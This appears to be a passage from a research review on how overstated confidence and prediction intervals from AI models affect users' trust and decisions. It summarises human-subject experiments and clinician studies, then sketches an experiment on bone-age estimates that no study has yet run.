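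An international standard, ISO/IEC's *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems*, became an approved project in August 2024 and was still listed at that early stage in May 2026. The British standards body BSI has published an outline of the proposal, which includes definitions, an overview of methods, and a clause of guidance and requirements. It is unclear from the outline whether developers will have to measure coverage.

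The guide by Harris and colleagues comes from a European research project involving several national measurement institutes, and is written for clinicians and for manufacturers of pulse-sensing devices. It describes tests of interval coverage and tests that compare errors with stated variances, and recommends choosing between them according to how people will use the predictions. It distinguishes "global" reliability over a whole test set, "local" reliability within a subset such as signals of similar quality, and "individual" reliability for a single prediction. Harris and colleagues consider only individual reliability relevant when a diagnosis depends on a single prediction.

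Nobody can tell from a single outcome how reliable a prediction is for an individual patient, but a manufacturer can measure coverage in groups of similar patients, particularly those whose predictions lie close to a treatment threshold. The good practice guide supports this by recommending tests on subsets of the data, but its recommendations are not binding.

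## How users respond to overstated confidence

The doctor in the glucose example trusts the stated standard deviation. Real users might notice that a model is overconfident and rely on it less, or they might ignore its uncertainty estimates altogether. Experiments can separately measure whether users notice overconfidence, whether it leads them to follow wrong advice more often, and whether it makes their final decisions worse. The best evidence on all three comes from tasks where users choose between categories and see the model's estimated probability that its answer is right. There is less evidence on numerical predictions with intervals, and even less from clinicians.

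### An AI that is right 70% of the time

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people to decide whether photos showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. (They later retitled the paper *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust, Reliance, and Decision Efficacy*.) Participants chose a city, saw an AI's suggestion with a percentage confidence, and could then change their answer. People without help got 65% of the photos right. The AI was a script that gave the right answer 70% of the time in every group. The groups differed only in the AI's average stated confidence, which was 60%, 70% or 80%.

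Each group had 42 people. They practised on 10 photos, said whether the AI's confidence was too low, about right or too high, and then classified 30 more. In the first experiment, nobody learned the correct answers. In the second, 126 new people were told that their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and got feedback during the practice round.

| Help for participants | Stated confidence | Recognized the fault | Adoption rate | Misuse rate | Disuse rate | Gain in accuracy (points) |
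|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 29% | 40% | 30% | 83% | 6.5 |
| None | 70% | – | 57% | 28% | 73% | 11.9 |
| None | 80% | 26% | 70% | 41% | 73% | 7.2 |
| Warning and feedback | 60% | 76% | 45% | 32% | 80% | 7.0 |
| Warning and feedback | 70% | – | 59% | 29% | 73% | 12.5 |
| Warning and feedback | 80% | 74% | 46% | 32% | 80% | 8.0 |

Without help, only 11 of 42 people recognized the overconfidence, fewer than the 14 expected from guessing among the three answers. Most thought the AI's confidence was appropriate, which is unsurprising because they had only their own uncertain answers to compare it with. Even someone who knew every correct answer would need about 140 photos to have an 80% chance of detecting that an AI stating 80% confidence was right only 70% of the time. The experiment therefore shows that people trust a confidence figure by default, but not that they are bad at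 judging one when they have the evidence.

The misuse rate rose from 28% with the calibrated AI to 41% with the overconfident one. This rate is probably the share of adopted advice that was wrong, rather than the share of wrong advice that people adopted. If it were the latter, and the disuse rate were likewise the share of right advice that people rejected, participants with the calibrated AI would have followed 28% of the wrong advice and 27% of the right advice, which is incompatible with their 57% adoption rate. Either way, people adopted more advice from the overconfident AI, and more of what they adopted was wrong.

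Overconfidence also reduced the AI's benefit to users' final answers by about 40%. Their accuracy still improved on their first answers, but by 7 points instead of 12. Underconfidence reduced the benefit slightly more. Every group saw a confidence figure with the AI's suggestions, so the experiment can't show whether an overstated figure is worse than none.

### When confidence points the wrong way

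In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. After a first attempt, participants saw advice from a simulated AI labelled as highly, moderately or slightly confident. The advice was right on half the puzzles. People in a pilot study had solved only about 26% of such puzzles unaided.

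On eight puzzles, correct advice had a high-confidence label and wrong advice had a low-confidence label. Accuracy on these rose by 20 percentage points. On seven puzzles the labels were reversed, and accuracy rose by only 2 points. The remaining five had the middle label.

The mismatched condition is more severe than ordinary overconfidence. Someone who follows confident advice and ignores hesitant advice is always right to do so on the matched puzzles and always wrong on the mismatched ones. An AI that is too sure on average can still be surer when it is right. For example, if a regression network halves all its standard deviations, its narrowest intervals still go to the same patients. A network comparable to the mismatched puzzles would give its narrowest intervals to its worst predictions, as the ensemble did for plastics with unusually high softening temperatures. The matched condition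 is also better than ordinary calibration, because a calibrated AI that is 70% sure is still wrong 30% of the time. The gap between 20 and 2 points is therefore weak evidence of how much harm halving every standard deviation would do.

Fregosi and colleagues also measured automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's wrong advice. They compared how often people gave up a correct first answer for wrong advice with how often they kept it. The result was 0.46 for mismatched advice and 0.14 for matched advice. A similar measure of rejecting right advice was 6.29 for mismatched advice and 0.54 for matched advice. Wrong advice was mismatched exactly when it sounded confident, so these figures show the effect of the confidence label itself. Each puzzle appeared in only one condition, and in the same order for everyone, so the comparison depends partly on which 15 puzzles the researchers chose.

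Participants rated the usefulness of advice on a four-point scale. High confidence raised the average rating from 1.87 to 2.48, while a match between confidence and correctness raised it from 2.09 to 2.21. Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people partly sensed when confidence and correctness didn't match, though confidence itself had a much larger effect on their ratings.

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that high confidence scores encouraged participants to let an AI decide even though they had not seen its prediction.

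### Adding an interval to a number

A user can move part of the way towards numeric advice, unlike a choice of city, and the uncertainty is in the same units as the outcome. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, tested whether adding an interval makes such advice more or less persuasive. In 12 studies, 17,615 participants predicted sports results, COVID-19 deaths or other people's preferences. They then saw a best guess from a model or a human adviser, with or without an interval, and in most studies chose whether to submit that guess or their own.

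Adding an interval to advice made people about 3 percentage points more likely to choose it. The effect went in this direction in 11 of the 12 studies and was statistically significant in seven. It did not depend on whether people had seen the adviser's past performance. In most studies it was sensible to follow the advice because its best guesses were more accurate than the participants' own. But intervals also made worthless advice more persuasive. When 1,233 people were shown random numbers as forecasts of baseball hits, adding a 90% interval raised the share of choices in favour of the forecast from 31.1% to 35.4%.

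According to the paper's abstract, the results did not depend on the width of the interval. In the study that tested this, people chose the advice 34.8% of the time without an interval, 40.6% with a 75% interval and 40.8% with a 95% interval. Both intervals express the same uncertainty at different nominal levels, so a reader who understood them perfectly should trust them equally. The similar results are therefore not evidence that people ignored uncertainty. To test how people respond to overconfidence, the researchers would have had to change the interval's width while keeping its nominal level the same.

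One of their baseball studies came close to doing this by accident. Some of its 1,205 participants saw good forecasts, with 90% intervals of ±9 hits. Others saw the same forecasts after the researchers had moved each one up or down by 5 to 8 hits, with intervals just as wide. If the errors of the good forecasts were roughly normal, the intervals around the shifted ones covered only about two-thirds of outcomes. (A footnote swaps the distortions used in this study and in the one with random numbers, which would change this estimate.)

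Everyone had first seen 15 earlier forecasts with their outcomes, and people were 8 percentage points less likely to follow the shifted forecasts, so they apparently recognized bad advice. Adding an interval raised the likelihood of following a forecast by about the same amount in both groups, roughly 2 points, which was not statistically significant, and the false intervals did not make people noticeably more suspicious than the true ones. Because the shifted forecasts were also less accurate, the study does not isolate the effect of overconfidence.

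### Any distribution will do

In *When Does Uncertainty Matter?*, McGrath, Mehta and colleagues (2020) varied a model's stated uncertainty while keeping its predictions the same. They asked 190 people to estimate monthly rents for seven apartments in Cambridge, Massachusetts. After a first estimate, participants saw the model's prediction and could revise their own. One group saw only the predicted rent. The other four groups each saw a different distribution around it: a normal curve with a standard deviation of $80, a normal curve with a standard deviation of $250, a skewed curve, or a curve with two peaks.

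Final estimates were on average $49 closer to the model's prediction when people saw a distribution than when they saw none. They were closest with the narrow curve, but the evidence for differences among the five groups was weak (p = 0.07). Even the wide curve, which should have made people more cautious than the narrow one, brought their estimates closer to the model's prediction than no curve did. People who saw no distribution had to guess how reliable the model was, so it is hard to say what a rational response would have been for them.

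In the practice round, the model's predictions for three apartments were off by $84, $40 and $510. The last error is more than six times the narrow curve's standard deviation of $80, but only about twice the wide curve's $250. Three apartments are very little evidence, but they suggest that the narrow curve was much too narrow and the wide one about right. People who saw the narrow curve had therefore just seen some evidence that the model was overconfident, but they still stayed closest to its predictions.

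Only participants with a strong background in machine learning clearly responded to the width of the curve. They changed their estimates much more for the narrow curve than for any other display, while the other participants showed no clear pattern. Only nine of these 52 experts saw the narrow curve. If the finding holds, experts are the most exposed to a false width because they are the ones who use it.

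McGrath and colleagues measured agreement with the model, not accuracy. To award bonuses, they treated the model's predictions as the true rents. Their results therefore cannot show whether the narrow curve made anyone's estimates less accurate. They also cite a study by Leffrang and Müller that found the opposite effect. In that study, more prominent displays of uncertainty made people less willing to follow forecasts of how many hospital beds COVID-19 patients would occupy.

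### How people misread uncertainty

The curve with two peaks put very little probability on the marked prediction, which lay between the peaks. People who saw this curve still ended up closer to the prediction than people who saw no distribution. They may have taken the curve as support for the prediction instead of reading where the probability was.

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tested a prototype with experts and found a more basic confusion. One expert asked how the forecast differed from its uncertainty. Such difficulties continued even with a note explaining how to read the display. Only five of the 44 comments about the uncertainty display or its explanation were positive.

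People can also mistake precision for knowledge. Gaertig and Simmons cite research in which people were more likely to choose advisers who gave more precise estimates, and preferred overconfident advisers to well-calibrated ones when they could not easily check accuracy. Users who make the same mistake would put more trust in an estimate of a child's bone age if its interval were too narrow.

In ordinary use, the effect of showing a range may depend on what people already expect. *Missing Pieces* (2024), a field study of gig drivers, predicted that showing ranges would lower drivers' trust in a tool's estimates and their reliance on it, but the different displays had no uniform effect. Drivers' intention to keep using the tool depended on how accurate they thought its estimates and their own expectations had been. A separate trust score did not help predict that intention.

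Stated uncertainty can still help users. *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023) reports an experiment with 445 people, who made better decisions when they saw calibrated uncertainty alongside the AI's prediction than when they saw the prediction alone. McGrath and colleagues describe a game in which players decided when to salt roads against snow. Error bars increased the players' profits, but explicit probabilities did not increase them further.

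### Does ignoring the width protect anyone?

A user who ignores the width cannot be misled by it. Suppose a doctor and a network each estimate a child's bone age with errors that have a standard deviation of 8 months and are independent of each other. The best weight on the network's estimate is

w = s² / (s² + σ²),

where s is the standard deviation of the doctor's errors and σ that of the network's. Here w is 0.5, and the combined estimate has a standard deviation of 5.7 months. If the network states a standard deviation of 4 months and the doctor believes it, w becomes 0.8 and the actual standard deviation is 6.6 months. That is worse than 5.7 but still better than the doctor's own 8.

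A doctor who trusts the network's stated uncertainty would be too confident in the combined estimate, expecting it to have a standard deviation of 3.6 months. The resulting 90% interval, about ±6 months, would cover only 63% of children. For a decision that depends on whether a bone age could be above some limit, this overconfidence matters more than the small loss of accuracy.

In the football study by Gaertig and Simmons, people who could adjust their own estimates gave the model's prediction a weight of about 0.3, with or without an interval. If a doctor always used that weight, the standard deviation of their error would be 6.1 months, which is lower than for the doctor who believed the false width. But a doctor with a fixed weight would not rely less on the prediction for a difficult X-ray, even when its interval was correctly wide.

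If users generally give AI advice too little weight, overstated confidence could help by making them rely on it more. Fregosi and colleagues cite an experiment by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which making an AI appear more confident than it was sometimes improved users' accuracy. *AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) provides evidence that doctors underweight AI. In that study, 372 Danish primary care physicians received the same diagnostic signal about urinary tract infections, labelled either as an AI prediction or as the result of a common dipstick test. With accuracy held constant, the physicians changed their beliefs 41% less when the signal was labelled as an AI prediction.

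Doctors' distrust of AI is a weak reason to leave a network overconfident. Their distrust would cancel the overconfidence only if the two errors were the same size, and doctors differ in how much they trust AI. Anyone who used the overconfident interval to decide about treatment would also get the wrong risk. If users later learned that the stated confidence was inflated, the errors would stop cancelling.

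### Studies with clinicians

Some clinicians say they want to see an AI's uncertainty. In interviews for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, one doctor asked for "confidence intervals, not just a score". But *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 scoping review, found only two studies that tested the effect of telling clinicians how certain an AI was. In one, this information improved diagnoses overall, but clinicians did worse when the AI stated high certainty. Automation bias is a possible explanation, according to the review.

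*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found that showing clinicians a skin-lesion classifier's certainty barely changed how closely their confidence in their own diagnoses followed it. When clinicians could see the certainty, their average confidence was 7.82 if the classifier was confident and 7.69 if it was uncertain. When they could not, the averages were 7.54 and 7.47, so displaying the certainty widened the gap by only about 0.06 points. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a clearer effect in a general experiment on AI-assisted decisions, where users' confidence in themselves moved towards the AI's stated confidence. If doctors respond in the same way, an overconfident network would also make them less likely to double-check their own conclusions.

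Unlike the people who classified city photos, doctors sometimes find out what happened to the patient. But in the experiments in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted an AI's suggestions. The paper notes that participants were not told whether the AI had been validated and probably assumed that it had. The task was also simpler than real practice, with only two possible actions and little information about each patient.

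Slow feedback makes overstated confidence harder for users to detect. A doctor who checks every outcome needs about 85 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that intervals labelled 90% contain the true value only 80% of the time. For bone age, there may be no outcome to check, since the true value is an average of many experts' estimates.

In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 patients without AI, with a recommended dose, and with a recommended dose and an explanation. Judged against an expert panel's doses, the clinicians were slightly more accurate with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study did not vary the stated uncertainty, and eight clinicians are too few to rule out a useful effect.

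### Warnings, feedback and silence

In the second experiment by Li and colleagues, warning people about the AI's overconfidence raised the share who recognized it from 26% to 74%. They also adopted wrong advice less often, and the misuse rate fell from 41% to 32%. But they rejected right advice more often, and their accuracy rose by 8.0 points, compared with 7.2 without the warning and 12.5 with the calibrated AI.

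The difference between 7.2 and 8.0 is not statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −2.4 to +4.0 points, so a substantial benefit is still possible. The two figures also come from separate experiments, and participants were not randomly assigned between them.

The wording of the warning may explain part of the extra distrust. Its example was an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, but the actual gap was 10. Someone who subtracted 20 points from a stated 80% would conclude that the AI was right 60% of the time, less often than an unaided person. Participants saw the AI's overall accuracy after the practice round, but their trust in its predictions still fell, even though they were as accurate as before.

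A developer who knows the size of the error can recalibrate the network instead of warning doctors, so that each doctor doesn't have to correct for it. Warnings are more useful when nobody can yet estimate the correction, for example when a hospital starts using a network on a new X-ray machine. Their wording would have to make clear that the intervals may be too narrow without implying that the predictions are bad.

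*Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways to correct users' confidence in themselves: asking them to consider why they might be wrong, asking them to treat judgments as bets, and giving them feedback on how well their confidence matched their accuracy. Feedback brought people's confidence closer to their accuracy, and so did considering why they might be wrong, although people found that more demanding. In a later study with an AI, calibrating people's confidence improved performance and made them less likely to reject correct advice. It did not make them less likely to accept wrong advice, and accepting wrong advice is the main danger with an overconfident model.

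Another option is selective prediction. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (2025) describes a form in which the human decides alone whenever the system withholds a prediction. Whether this works for an overconfident regression network depends on the rule for withholding. If the system hides every bone-age estimate with an interval wider than 30 months, halving all the widths lets many bad estimates through. Halving them doesn't affect a rule that hides the widest fifth, because the ranking stays the same.

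### The missing experiment

As with classification, users of medical regression models will probably tend to believe a stated uncertainty that they cannot check. The size of the effect does not carry over, because a guess at which city a photo shows is either right or wrong, while a predicted dose can be slightly or dangerously wrong, and a doctor can adjust it. A percentage is also easier to act on than an interval, and many people seem to treat an interval as a sign of quality whatever its width.

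None of these studies measures how doctors' decisions change when the same numeric predictions come with prediction intervals of different widths. An experiment could ask doctors to estimate bone ages from X-rays, show them a network's estimates, and let them revise their own. One group would see no intervals, one would see correct 90% intervals, and one would see intervals half as wide, also labeled 90%. The researchers would record the error of the final estimates, decisions on cases near a treatment threshold, and how often doctors thought the intervals contained the true value. The group without intervals is needed to show whether an interval that is too narrow is worse than no interval.

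Such a study would need nearly 4,000 independent choices per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3 percentage points in how often people follow advice, as in the work of Gaertig and Simmons. Each group would need 200 or more doctors with 20 X-rays each, since one doctor's choices are not independent. If overconfidence has an effect as large as in the city photos, far fewer choices would be enough.

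The closest design is a trial registered at UCSF with a planned 100 participants. It compares diagnoses made with and without 95% confidence intervals around an AI's predictions, some of which are deliberately misleading. The intervals are for the probability of a disease, not for a quantity such as a patient's dose or bone age. The trial examines whether intervals make misleading advice more or less harmful as a secondary analysis, and its power calculation covers only the main effects.
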